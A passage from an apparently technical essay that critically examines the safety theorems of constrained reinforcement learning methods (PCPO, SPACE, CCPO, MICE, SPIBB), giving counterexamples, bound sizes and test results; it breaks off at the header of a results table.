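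$$J_R(\pi_{k+1}) - J_R(\pi_k) \ge \underbrace{L_R(\pi_{k+1}) - J_R(\pi_k)}_{\text{surrogate gain}} - \underbrace{\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \bar{D}_{TV}}_{\text{error term}},$$

where $\bar{D}_{TV}$ is $D_{TV}$ averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

The trust region limits the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality bounds $D_{TV}$ by $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average $D_{TV}$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and the error term is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is the right side of Theorem 3.1. For cost, the inequality is reversed and gives an upper bound. The projection has brought the cost surrogate to at most $h$, so only the error term can push the real cost over the limit.

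The remaining step is to show that the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$. When the current policy is safe, this holds for the reason given in the worked example, that projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point already in the set. The proof therefore assumes that the constraint set is convex.

An unsafe current policy lies outside the constraint set, so Yang and colleagues define a larger set containing all policies whose estimated cost is no higher than the current policy's. Because the current policy belongs to this larger set, projecting the intermediate policy onto it keeps the KL divergence within $\delta$. Continuing the projection to the actual cost limit adds at most $b^2/(2a^T H^{-1}a)$.

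### Checking the steps

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and the proof switches the order. The trust region limits $D_{KL}(\pi_{k+\frac12} \| \pi_k)$, but the projection inequality starts from $D_{KL}(\pi_k \| \pi_{k+\frac12})$. Yang and colleagues argue that the two are nearly equal when the policies are close, which is true for small steps. If one policy takes an action with probability 0.90 and the other with 0.89, the two divergences are 0.00054 and 0.00052. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, they are 0.37 and 0.51.

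Ordering the KL arguments in the trust region as TRPO does would close this gap. The trust region would then limit $D_{KL}(\pi_k \| \pi_{k+\frac12})$ directly, and the projection inequality would give $D_{KL}(\pi_k \| \pi_{k+1}) \le \delta$. Pinsker's inequality holds for either order.

The convexity assumption is harder to satisfy. The cost surrogate is linear in the action probabilities, so the set of all possible policies that meet the limit is convex. If two settings of a neural network's weights meet the limit, the policy halfway between their action probabilities also meets it, but the network may be unable to represent that policy. The linearised constraint set is convex because it is a half-space, but a proof that relies on it applies only to the approximation.

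The proof also drops the surrogate gain from the reward inequality, which is valid only if that gain is at least zero. Achiam and colleagues justify this step for CPO by noting that the update maximises the surrogate over a set that contains the current policy, whose gain is zero. This argument does not cover PCPO, because its final policy does not maximise the surrogate, and Yang and colleagues drop the term without comment.

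In the quadratic model the step is sound for the KL projection from a safe policy. Write $\Delta = \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k$ for the whole update and $\eta H^{-1}g$ for the reward step. From the nearest point of a convex set, the direction back to the original point never makes an acute angle with the direction to another point of the set, if $H$ defines the angles. Taking the current policy as that other point gives

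$$(\eta H^{-1} g - \Delta)^T H\, (-\Delta) \le 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g^T \Delta \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\, \Delta^T H \Delta \ge 0.$$

The predicted reward therefore cannot fall. In the earlier example with $b = -0.5$, the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.232, and the surrogate actually gained 0.472. Yang and colleagues derive this inequality in their convergence analysis but do not use it to justify the step in Theorem 3.1.

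Neither theorem covers the L2 projection, which can lower the reward surrogate even when the current policy is safe. Suppose $H$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $a = (1,\,1)$ are as in the example, but $g = (2,\,1)$ and the current policy is exactly on its limit. The reward step goes to about $(0.35,\, 0.71)$, and the L2 projection then moves it to $(-0.18,\, 0.18)$, where the reward surrogate is 0.18 lower than before the update. The KL projection would end at $(0.14,\, -0.14)$, with a gain of 0.14.

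### A counterexample for unsafe policies

The argument for dropping the surrogate gain requires the current policy to be in the constraint set. If the policy violates the constraint, the projection may have to reduce reward. In the example with $b = 2$, the reward surrogate fell by 1.728. Theorem 3.2 does not account for this loss.

A problem with a single decision shows the error. The agent chooses between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and then the episode ends, so $\gamma = 0$. The current policy takes the risky action 90% of the time. Its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.9, and the cost limit is 0.5, so the violation is 0.4.

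Both error terms in Theorem 3.2 contain the factor $\gamma$, so they are zero here. Under the theorem, reward then cannot fall and cost must end at 0.5 or less. To meet the cost limit, the agent must take the risky action at most half the time. This lowers its reward from 0.9 to 0.5 or less, so no algorithm can satisfy both inequalities.

PCPO's reward step makes the risky action slightly more likely, and an exact projection then reduces its probability to 0.5. Cost ends exactly at the limit, as the cost inequality requires. Reward falls by 0.4, which contradicts the reward inequality.

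The inequality can also fail when $\gamma > 0$. Suppose the agent faces the same choice forever with $\gamma = 0.995$ and still takes the risky action 90% of the time, but the cost limit allows only 89.9%. The total cost is then 0.2 over its limit, and correcting this lowers total reward by 0.2. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Theorem 3.2 allows a fall of only about 0.14. With the larger $\delta = 10^{-4}$ that Yang and colleagues used, the inequality holds in this example, but only because the error term is large enough to cover the loss that the bound leaves out.

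In the quadratic model the repair is simple. Restoring the surrogate term gives

$$J_R(\pi_{k+1}) - J_R(\pi_k) \ge -\,b\,\frac{g^T H^{-1} a}{a^T H^{-1} a} - \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\delta + \frac{b^2}{a^T H^{-1} a}}.$$

The fraction after $b$ is the reward lost per unit of cost removed. It is 1 in the one-step problem, which accounts for the fall of 0.4, and 0.88 in the example with $b = 2$. Unlike the error term, this loss remains when $\gamma$ is zero, and no choice of step size reduces it.

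The cost inequality still holds because its proof uses the cost surrogate instead of discarding it. But the proof also depends on an estimate of the KL divergence that Yang and colleagues derive for small violations. Suppose a policy chooses the risky action 50% of the time and the limit allows 10%. With the action's probability as the parameter, the quadratic formula gives 0.32 for the change from 50% to 10%, but the true KL divergence is 0.37. For large violations, the bound on how far the update moves the policy can therefore fail, which would invalidate the proof of the cost inequality.

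### How large the bounds are

Yang and colleagues used $\delta = 10^{-4}$ in all their tasks and $\gamma = 0.995$ in the robot tasks. With these settings Theorem 3.1 permits an excess cost of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \times 10^{-4}} \times 0.995}{0.005^2}\;\epsilon_C \approx 563\,\epsilon_C.$$

If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the permitted excess is about 56. The point mass in the Circle task has a cost limit of 5, so the theorem's bound on its cost is about 61. Every policy satisfies this bound, because a run lasts 50 steps and each step costs at most 1, which limits the discounted cost to about 44.

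Most of the 563 comes from dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$ converts a per-step amount into a discounted total. The other is there because a single changed action can affect the states the robot visits for about 200 steps afterwards. In the two traffic tasks, $\gamma$ is 0.999, which raises the multiple to about 14,100. The cost limit in those tasks is zero.

Reducing the step size $\delta$ lowers the bound only slowly, because the bound depends on the square root of $\delta$. With $\epsilon_C$ still at 0.1, limiting the excess to 1 would require $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, about 3,000 times smaller than the value in the experiments. The reward steps would be 56 times shorter, so covering the distance of 1,000 ordinary updates would take about 56,000 updates, each with newly recorded runs.

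Holding $\epsilon_C$ fixed makes the theorem look somewhat weaker than it is, since $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. If it shrinks in proportion to the length of the step, $\delta \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ would be enough. The trust region does not ensure this, because it limits the average change over visited states, while $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over states. Behaviour in a rare state may change far more than the average. No one can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update either, because it depends on the new policy and includes states that the recorded runs may never have reached.

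Achiam and colleagues met the same difficulty with an update that, starting from a safe policy, would guarantee that the return never falls and the cost never exceeds its limit. The update subtracts the worst-case error from the reward surrogate and adds it to the cost surrogate before comparing the sum with the limit. They did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice, so CPO keeps the trust region, which has a weaker guarantee.

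The bound allows PCPO to exceed its limit by up to 56, though violations that large may be rare. If PCPO stays within the limit in an experiment with these settings, the theorem does not account for that result.

### Linearised limits

Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 describe an update that meets the limit on the cost surrogate exactly. The program meets only a linear approximation of that limit, and the difference matters most for unsafe policies.

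The same thing happens in the one-step problem. A network would typically store the probability $p$ of the risky action as a number $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $p = 0.9$ this curve has a slope of only 0.09. To remove a violation of 0.4, the linearised projection lowers $\theta$ by $0.4/0.09 \approx 4.4$, which takes $p$ past the limit of 0.5 to about 0.10. The agent loses 0.80 of reward, twice as much as necessary.

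The error can also leave the agent unsafe. Starting from $p = 0.5$ with a limit of 0.1, the slope is 0.25 and the projection lowers $\theta$ by 1.6. This brings $p$ to 0.168, so the real cost is still 0.068 over the limit. At $\gamma = 0$, the cost bound in Theorem 3.2 allows no excess over the limit. An exact projection satisfies this bound, but the update that the program computes violates it.

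The same error is negligible at PCPO's step size when the update starts from a safe policy. With $p = 0.1$, a limit of 0.102 and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the update exceeds the limit by about 0.00002.

### Sampling error

The theorems also treat $J_C(\pi_k)$ and the advantages as known, while PCPO estimates them from recorded runs. In the point-mass Circle task, one update uses 50,000 steps, or 1,000 runs. If a tenth of the runs cost 44 and the rest cost nothing, as in the first section's example, the average cost is 4.4. An estimate from 1,000 runs then has a standard error of about 0.4, which is tolerable with a limit of 5.

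Fewer runs make the estimate much worse. Yang and colleagues repeated some experiments with 1% of the data, which is 500 steps, or ten runs, per update. The standard error rises to 4.2, and in about 35% of batches none of the ten runs goes wrong, so the estimated cost is zero. They found that reward and cost fluctuated more, although PCPO still did better than CPO.

Even the full-size experiments sometimes used few runs. In the traffic-light task, one update used 25 runs of 400 steps, or 10,000 steps in total. If 2% of runs contain an accident, about 60% of such batches record none. Those batches contain no evidence of the danger, so PCPO's projection cannot correct for it.

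### Underestimated cost

More runs do not remove every error, because many algorithms also rely on a critic, a second network that learns to predict future cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that critics tend to underestimate this cost and that this causes many of the violations during training.

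The bias comes from choosing among noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too low in three cases out of four. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, the estimated cost of its choice is therefore 9.5 on average. With ten such actions, the average is almost exactly 9. The critic then learns the values of earlier states from these low estimates, so the error spreads backwards through the run.

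Neural policies don't compare every action in this way, but while they break the limit they move towards actions with low predicted cost, which favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Gao and colleagues compared predicted costs with averages over 1,000 fresh runs of the current policy. The critics consistently underestimated cost for both CPO and PID Lagrangian, a multiplier method whose weight also responds to the size and trend of the violation. They plot the bias as curves and give no figure for its typical size. They also did not measure it for PCPO, so we can only infer its importance there from CPO, which uses the same cost surrogate.

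A biased critic probably affects PCPO more on some tasks than on others. PCPO computes the violation $b$ from the recorded runs, so the bias mainly distorts the cost gradient $a$. Yang and colleagues estimated advantages by mixing recorded costs with the critic's predictions, using a weight between 0 and 1. For the point mass they set the weight to 1, which uses the recorded costs to the end of the run, so the critic's errors do not bias the gradient. For the four-legged robot they set it to 0.5, which relies heavily on the critic.

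Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores recently visited states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent comes near these states again, MICE adds an artificial cost:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}.$$

The sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, $\ell_i$ is the distance to each, and $\xi = 0.001$. Before normalisation, the artificial cost is about 3.2 for ten exact matches and 0.1 for ten states at distance 1. This cost is multiplied by a weight $\beta$, which rises when the critic's predicted cost is below the cost in the recorded runs and falls when it is above.

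Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six random seeds per method. They report far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, at similar reward. The improvement does not seem to come from caution alone. When they replaced the artificial cost with a constant, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A simpler correction, training two critics and using the higher prediction, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

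The theorem for MICE lowers CPO's cost bound by a safety margin $I$, the expected total of the artificial cost. The large error term stays the same. The proof still assumes the true cost advantages are known, so the theorem does not cover the critic's errors that motivated the method. The proof also calculates the margin from states visited by the old policy, although $I$ is defined over states visited by the new one. Because $\beta$ contains a factor that shrinks towards zero with each update, the margin eventually disappears.

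### Average cost and the worst run

Even with a perfect critic and unlimited data, the guarantee would cover only the average cost. Markov's inequality gives the tightest bound on single runs that follows from the average alone. If costs are never negative and average at most 5, then at most 5/44 of runs, or about 11%, can cost 44 or more. The policy from the first section, which is outside the strip in one run in ten, is already close to this bound. Preventing individual dangerous actions takes another mechanism, such as a shield that overrides them.

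### Testing a policy before using it

Sampling error, at least, can be addressed directly by testing the new policy statistically before adopting it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum performance and a tolerated error probability $q$. The algorithm returns a policy that falls short of the minimum with probability at most $q$. If it cannot find a policy that passes the test, it reports that it found no solution.

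The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. The separation is necessary because a search through many policies is likely to find one that looks good by luck. If each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability $q$, testing two policies on the same data can double the chance of passing a bad one.

The test estimates the candidate's return from recorded runs, without running the candidate. It multiplies each run's return by an importance weight, the probability of the run's actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the policy that recorded them. On average this gives the candidate's true return, without a critic or a linear approximation. But the weights can be extreme. If the candidate is 10% more likely to take each of the 50 actions in a run, that run's weight is about 117.

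A confidence bound then turns the weighted returns into a minimum that the candidate's true return exceeds with probability $1-q$. The strictest version, from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) by the same three researchers, caps each weighted return at a value $c$ and subtracts

$$\frac{7c\,\ln(2/q)}{3(m-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/q)}{m}}$$

from their average, where $m$ is the number of test runs and $s$ the standard deviation of the capped returns. Returns must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The same test can check a cost limit if the saving relative to the highest possible cost serves as the return.

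Suppose the candidate policy's true cost is 4 for the point mass in Circle, where the limit is 5 and the highest possible cost is 44. Certifying with 95% confidence that the policy respects the limit takes about 1,900 test runs if the importance weights are close enough to 1 to ignore, and about 21,000 if the weights require a cap of 10 and produce a standard deviation of 1. PCPO used 1,000 runs for a whole update. These figures are only illustrations, but they agree with Thomas and colleagues' remark that their guarantees tend to require more data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

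Two other bounds, one based on the t-test and the other on resampling the data, are usually tighter and so need fewer runs, but they rest on assumptions that are typically false. Thomas and colleagues compared all three, with a tolerated error rate of 5%, on artificial data that contained occasional very large values, as importance-weighted returns do. In 100,000 trials the strict bound was never wrong, which shows how cautious it is, while the resampling bound was wrong about 5% of the time at every sample size. All three assume that the environment stays the same between recording and use.

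The risk accumulates when the algorithm repeats the test. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds was at most $2q$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $\min(1, kq)$. At $q = 0.05$, the bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and no longer gives any assurance. Stricter tests can restore the assurance with a moderate increase in runs, because the required number grows only with $\ln(2/q)$. Keeping the total risk over 2,000 rounds at 5% takes about three times as many runs per test as a single test at that level.

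An alternative is to change the policy only where there is enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which starts from a baseline policy and counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for that action, and it optimises the remaining probabilities. Suppose the baseline goes left 60% of the time, right 30% and stops 10%, and the data contain too few stops. SPIBB then leaves stopping at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of left and right looks better. With high probability, the resulting policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

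The strength of this guarantee depends on the threshold, which must be high enough for safety and low enough to permit any improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* proves safety for a sufficiently high threshold. A later variant, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), used a threshold of 10 because it gave the best compromise in experiments. Counting also requires the same states to recur, which rarely happens when a robot's position and speed vary continuously.

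SPIBB sets no separate limit on cost. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche, 2021) adds safety constraints for problems with finitely many states and actions.

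## What is proved about repeated updates

The single-update bounds do not show that reward rises over many updates. Theorem 4.1 of Yang and colleagues is meant to address this by describing where PCPO converges and how much the reward increases with each update.

A stationary point is a policy that the update leaves unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the return is smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change abruptly. With smoothness constant $M$, moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Md$. The true change in reward then stays close to the linear estimate:

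$$J_R(\theta_k + \Delta) \ge J_R(\theta_k) + g^T\Delta - \tfrac{M}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

Yang and colleagues state the theorem for a function $f = -J_R$ to be minimised. The signs below are for reward.

### Where the two projections come to rest

On the cost limit, a policy is stationary if the projection exactly cancels the reward step. The reward step moves along $H^{-1}g$. The KL projection moves back along $H^{-1}a$ and the L2 projection along $a$, so the conditions are

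$$g = \nu a \quad \text{(KL)}, \qquad H^{-1}g = \nu a \quad \text{(L2)}, \qquad \nu \ge 0.$$

The KL condition is the one we want because, if the reward and cost gradients point the same way, every small change that raises reward also raises cost, so no permitted change helps. CPO and ordinary projected gradient descent stop at the same points. ESIEE's *Projected gradient descent* illustrates how the latter stops when the constraint blocks the direction of improvement.

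The L2 condition has no such meaning, because PCPO with the L2 projection can stop where improvement is possible and can also leave a point where it is not. Both happen with $H = \mathrm{diag}(4,\,1)$ and $a = (1,\,1)$ from the worked example when the policy is on its limit. If $g = (4,\,1)$, the reward step goes along $(1,\,1)$ and the L2 projection brings the policy straight back, even though raising the first parameter by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 would gain 0.3 in reward at no predicted cost. If $g = (1,\,1)$, no permitted change gains reward, but the L2 update with $\delta = 0.5$ still moves the policy to about $(-0.34,\, 0.34)$.

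The theorem states that PCPO "converges" to these points, but the proof only shows what must be true if the policy stops changing, not that it ever does. In projected gradient descent, the steps shrink with the gradient because each step is at most as long as the step size times the gradient's length. But PCPO's reward step always has the same quadratic KL, $\delta$, however small the gradient is.

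Suppose the policy has one parameter $\theta$, with $J_R = -\theta^2/2$, $H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.005$, and is far from the cost limit. Every step then has length 0.1. Starting from $\theta = 0.05$, the policy alternates between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ and never reaches the optimum at $\theta = 0$. This is less of a problem when the stationary point is on the cost limit, because the reward gradient need not vanish there and the projection cancels a reward step of any length.

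For the KL projection, Theorem 4.1 also gives a minimum gain for each update:

$$J_R(\theta_{k+1}) - J_R(\theta_k) \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\,\Delta^T H \Delta - \frac{M}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

This follows from smoothness and the projection inequality of the previous section, and it holds for a policy inside a fixed convex set. The gain is positive if the smallest singular value of $H$ exceeds $M\eta/2$. The singular values of $H$ are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal axes. In the one-parameter example, $\eta = 2$ and $M = 1$, so the two sides are equal and the theorem guarantees no gain, which is consistent with the endless jumping in that example. But PCPO constructs a new half-space at every update, and an unsafe policy starts outside it, so the inequality does not apply to recovery from an unsafe policy.

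### A counterexample for the L2 projection

For the L2 projection, Theorem 4.1 states that if no singular value of $H$ exceeds 1, then

$$J_R(\theta_{k+1}) - J_R(\theta_k) \ge \left(\frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{M}{2}\right)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

This is false, and one update is enough to show it. Let the reward be $\theta_1 + 10\,\theta_2$, so that $f = -(\theta_1 + 10\,\theta_2)$, and let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = 0.01, \qquad \theta_1 + \theta_2 \le 0.$$

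The largest singular value is 1, as the theorem requires. The gradient never changes, so $M = 0$. Starting from the origin, which is on the limit:

- $g = (1,\,10)$ and $H^{-1}g = (100,\,10)$, so $g^T H^{-1} g = 200$ and $\eta = \sqrt{0.02/200} = 0.01$.
- The reward step goes to $(1,\,0.1)$, which is 1.1 over the limit.
- The L2 projection subtracts 0.55 from each parameter and ends at $(0.45,\,-0.45)$.

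Reward changes by $0.45 - 4.5 = -4.05$, so $f$ rises by 4.05. By the theorem, $f$ should fall by at least $100 \times 0.405 = 40.5$. Each later update repeats the same move, so the policy keeps moving along its limit and loses 4.05 in reward each time. From the same start, the KL projection would end at about $(-0.09,\,0.09)$ and increase reward by 0.80.

The proof starts correctly. The projection inequality for Euclidean distance gives $g^T H^{-1}\Delta \ge \lVert\Delta\rVert^2/\eta$, and in the example both sides are 40.5. But reward depends on $g^T\Delta$, without the $H^{-1}$. To remove it, Yang and colleagues write $H^{-1}$ in terms of the singular values $\sigma_i$ and the axes $u_i$ of $H$, and then drop the axes:

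$$g^T\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, u_i u_i^T\Big)\Delta \;=\; \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\; g^T\Delta.$$

The left side weights each component of the movement separately, which in the example gives $100 \times 0.45 - 10 \times 0.45 = 40.5$. The right side treats the matrix as a sum of plain numbers and gives $101 \times (-4.05) \approx -409$, so the two sides have opposite signs.

The condition on the singular values does not help either. With a single parameter there are no axes to drop, and the inequality holds only if $H$ is at least 1, the reverse of what the theorem assumes. With several parameters, no condition on the overall size of the singular values is enough, because multiplying $H$ by 100 leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Reducing $\delta$ does not change the direction either. With $\delta$ a hundred times smaller, the policy ends at $(0.045,\,-0.045)$ and still loses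 reward.

Optimisation researchers knew of this problem long before PCPO. Wu and Xie (2025), in *On resolution of L1-norm minimization via a two-metric adaptive projection method*, recall Bertsekas's observation that scaling a step by a matrix and then applying a Euclidean projection may fail to improve the objective, however small the step size, even if the matrix is the inverse Hessian. *Two MetricProjection* identifies this as the main difficulty in designing such methods. One known fix requires the scaling matrix to be diagonal for a suitable subset of the coordinates. PCPO's L2 version has no such requirement.

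### The condition number of H

Yang and colleagues use the theorem to suggest choosing between the projections based on the singular values of $H$. They derive that the L2 projection improves reward only if the condition number of $H$, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, is below $2\lVert g\rVert^2/(M^2\delta)$.

This derivation contains a second error. From the requirement $\eta < 2/M$ they obtain

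$$\frac{M^2\delta}{2} < g^T H^{-1} g \le \sigma_{\max}(H^{-1})\,\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

and then replace $\sigma_{\max}(H^{-1})$ with $\sigma_{\min}(H)$. The largest singular value of an inverse is *one divided by* the smallest singular value of the original. In the example these are 100 and 0.01. The mistaken version puts $g^T H^{-1} g$ at no more than $0.01 \times 101 = 1.01$, when it is actually 200.

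With the correct value, the requirement becomes $\sigma_{\min}(H) < 2\lVert g\rVert^2/(M^2\delta)$. This is an upper limit on the smallest singular value, whereas Yang and colleagues had a lower limit. It does not limit the condition number. A badly conditioned $H$ may still be a reason to avoid the L2 projection, because $g$ and $H^{-1}g$ can then point in very different directions, as they do in the counterexample. But the theorem gives no threshold for choosing between the two projections.

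### SPACE's convergence theorem

SPACE uses a baseline policy, an existing policy that guides learning and may itself be unsafe. After the reward step, each update projects the policy first onto a region around the baseline policy and then onto the linearised constraint set. SPACE comes with a more ambitious theorem than PCPO. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, state how many updates the method needs to get close to a stationary point. With the KL projection, a policy $\theta^*$ is close enough if

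$$g^T(\theta - \theta^*) \le \varepsilon$$

for every $\theta$ that satisfies both constraints. No permitted move then has a predicted gain above $\varepsilon$. The theorem promises such a policy within a number of updates of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so ten times the accuracy may take a hundred times as many updates.

The proof is a counting argument. Until the policy is close enough, each update is supposed to raise reward by at least

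$$\frac{M\varepsilon^2}{2\,\big(G + D\,\sigma_{\max}(H)/\eta\big)^2},$$

where $G$ is the largest possible length of the gradient and $D$ bounds the diameter of the two constraint sets. Reward on a bounded set cannot rise forever, so the updates must eventually get there.

The argument depends on a specially chosen step size $\eta$ at each update. The formula for $\eta$ in the proof contains the policies that the update will reach, and these depend on $\eta$. Yang and colleagues do not show that the resulting equation has a positive solution, or that $\eta$ stays above some fixed positive value. If $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the guaranteed gain shrinks with $\eta^2$, and the count of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates no longer follows.

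The L2 half of this theorem does not repeat the error with the sum of scalars. The supplement keeps the difference between the two products as a separate term, $Q = g^T H^{-1}\Delta - g^T\Delta$, and chooses $\eta$ to absorb it. In the counterexample above this is impossible. To meet SPACE's assumptions, confine the example to a large disc around the origin and let the disc be the region around the baseline policy, so that the second projection changes nothing. The step-size formula is then

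$$\eta = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{M\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + Q}, \qquad \Delta = \eta\,(45,\,-45).$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = 4050\,\eta^2$ and $Q = 4455\,\eta$. Substituting these and cancelling gives $4050\,M\eta + 4455 = 4050$, which no positive $\eta$ satisfies. Reward falls at every positive step size, so the L2 half of the theorem fails on the same example as PCPO's, and for the same reason.

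Neural policies do not meet the assumptions of the KL half either. The constraint sets must be compact (closed and bounded), but the half-spaces that SPACE projects onto are unbounded. The true constraint sets must also be convex in the network's parameters, which they may not be. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically. Halfway between the two settings, both units are the same, and the network generally computes something else, which may break the cost limit. Yang and colleagues concede in the supplement that the bound on the sets' diameter is too strong in practice. In their experiments, they also kept $\delta$ fixed for each task and did not compute the step sizes that the proof requires.

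The program's update also differs from the one in the proof, where the second projection starts from the result of the first. To save computation, the program calculates both corrections from the policy after the reward step and subtracts both. If the two limits coincided, it would subtract the same correction twice.

### CCPO: projecting gradients

The L2 projection can remove the reward gain when it removes the excess cost. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) avoids this by projecting gradients instead of the policy. Its method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), has no constraint set to project onto.

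It has no cost limit $h$ either. CCPO works with a measure of risk, $F$, defined for each state by

$$F^\pi(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,(1 - u(s))\;\mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(s')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The function $u(s)$ is zero in a safe state and approaches 1 as the violation grows. If $u$ were always 0 or 1, a violation $N$ steps ahead would count as $\gamma^N$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.90 for a violation ten steps ahead and 0.13 for one 200 steps ahead. The risk is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint from that state, which is much stricter than requiring the average cost to be below a limit.

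Let $q$ be the direction in parameter space that lowers average risk over the starting states fastest. If $g$ and $q$ form an obtuse angle, following one partly undoes the other. CCPO then removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g^+ = g - \frac{g^T q}{\lVert q\rVert^2}\,q, \qquad q^+ = q - \frac{g^T q}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

To first order, moving along $g^+$ raises reward without affecting risk, and moving along $q^+$ lowers risk without affecting reward. Positive combinations of the two form a cone, and every direction inside it improves both. CCPO uses

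$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\;\frac{\lVert q\rVert\, g^+ + \lVert g\rVert\, q^+}{\lVert g\rVert + \lVert q\rVert},$$

whose weights give the two parts equal length, so that a large gradient cannot drown out a small one.

In the counterexample, with cost in place of risk, $g = (1,\,10)$ and $q = (-1,\,-1)$. A step along their sum, $(0,\,9)$, raises cost. The CCPO direction is about $(-1.34,\, 0.63)$, which raises reward by 5.0 and lowers cost by 0.70 per unit of step size.

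The first guarantee concerns a single update. If reward and risk are smooth, with constants $M_R$ and $M_F$, a conflicting update strictly raises reward and strictly lowers risk whenever

$$0 < \eta < \min\left(\frac{1}{2M_R},\; \frac{1}{2M_F}\right).$$

The same step size works at any angle $\psi$ between the gradients except 180°. As $\psi$ approaches 180°, the first-order gain shrinks with $\sin^2\psi$, but so does the bound on the squared step length, which limits the loss from curvature. The gain can still become tiny, since $\sin^2\psi$ is only 0.03 at 170°.

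When the gradients are exactly opposite, no update can improve both objectives, as in the previous section's choice between a risky and a safe action. CCPO switches to $q$ alone once the gradients are nearly opposite. The guarantee of joint improvement doesn't cover these updates, because they may lower reward.

### How many updates CCPO needs

A second theorem, covering the whole sequence of updates, shows that CCPO's risk comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable risk after a finite number of updates and stays there. At some later update, the policy is also approximately stationary, meaning that the reward gradient is nearly zero or nearly parallel to the risk gradient. This is the same kind of condition as for PCPO's KL projection. If the lowest achievable risk is high, the theorem still holds but the policy is not safe.

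Hao and colleagues give an explicit bound on the number of updates. With the largest step size and thresholds that the theorem permits, the bound on reaching low risk is about 256 million updates if both tolerances are 0.1 and every constant of the problem that we are free to choose equals 1, including the largest gradient lengths and the smoothness constants. Halving the risk tolerance multiplies this number by 16. The bound describes the worst case, and real runs may be far quicker, but it cannot explain good results after one or two thousand updates.

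The theorem also assumes that the gradient of risk is large wherever risk is well above its minimum, so the policy can never get stuck on a plateau or in a poor local optimum. Researchers have proved a property of this kind for softmax policies in problems with finitely many states and actions, but it remains an assumption for neural networks.

Both theorems also require exact gradients. The program estimates $g$ and $q$ from recorded runs and a learned critic, and Hao and colleagues assume only that the errors vanish in the limit of perfect estimation. With a finite batch, an error in $q$ can turn a small predicted improvement into a decline, most likely when the gradients nearly oppose each other. The risk signal also weakens once a state is badly unsafe, because the factor $1 - u(s)$ multiplies all later risk. Hao and colleagues note that the signal is more useful for avoiding violations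 than for recovering from them, and PCPO makes its largest corrections during recovery.

### Tests of CCPO

The first test was a braking problem small enough to solve exactly. A vehicle approaches an obstacle and must stop in time while minimizing a cost that counts braking effort, jerky changes and speed. Hao and colleagues trained each method for 1,600 updates and tested it from the same 15 starting states. CCPO always stopped in time, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. In a further evaluation, the mean gap was 1.42% and the worst 4.90%. CPO also stopped in time but had a mean gap of 39.44%. CUP, a multiplier method and a penalty method each failed from at least one starting state.

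They then tested the methods on four simulated navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of safety benchmarks, with five random seeds per method. They included PCRPO, which projects conflicting gradients but combines them with equal weights, and FRI, which learns the set of states from which safety is achievable. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, followed by the return, averaged over the last tenth of training.

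| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
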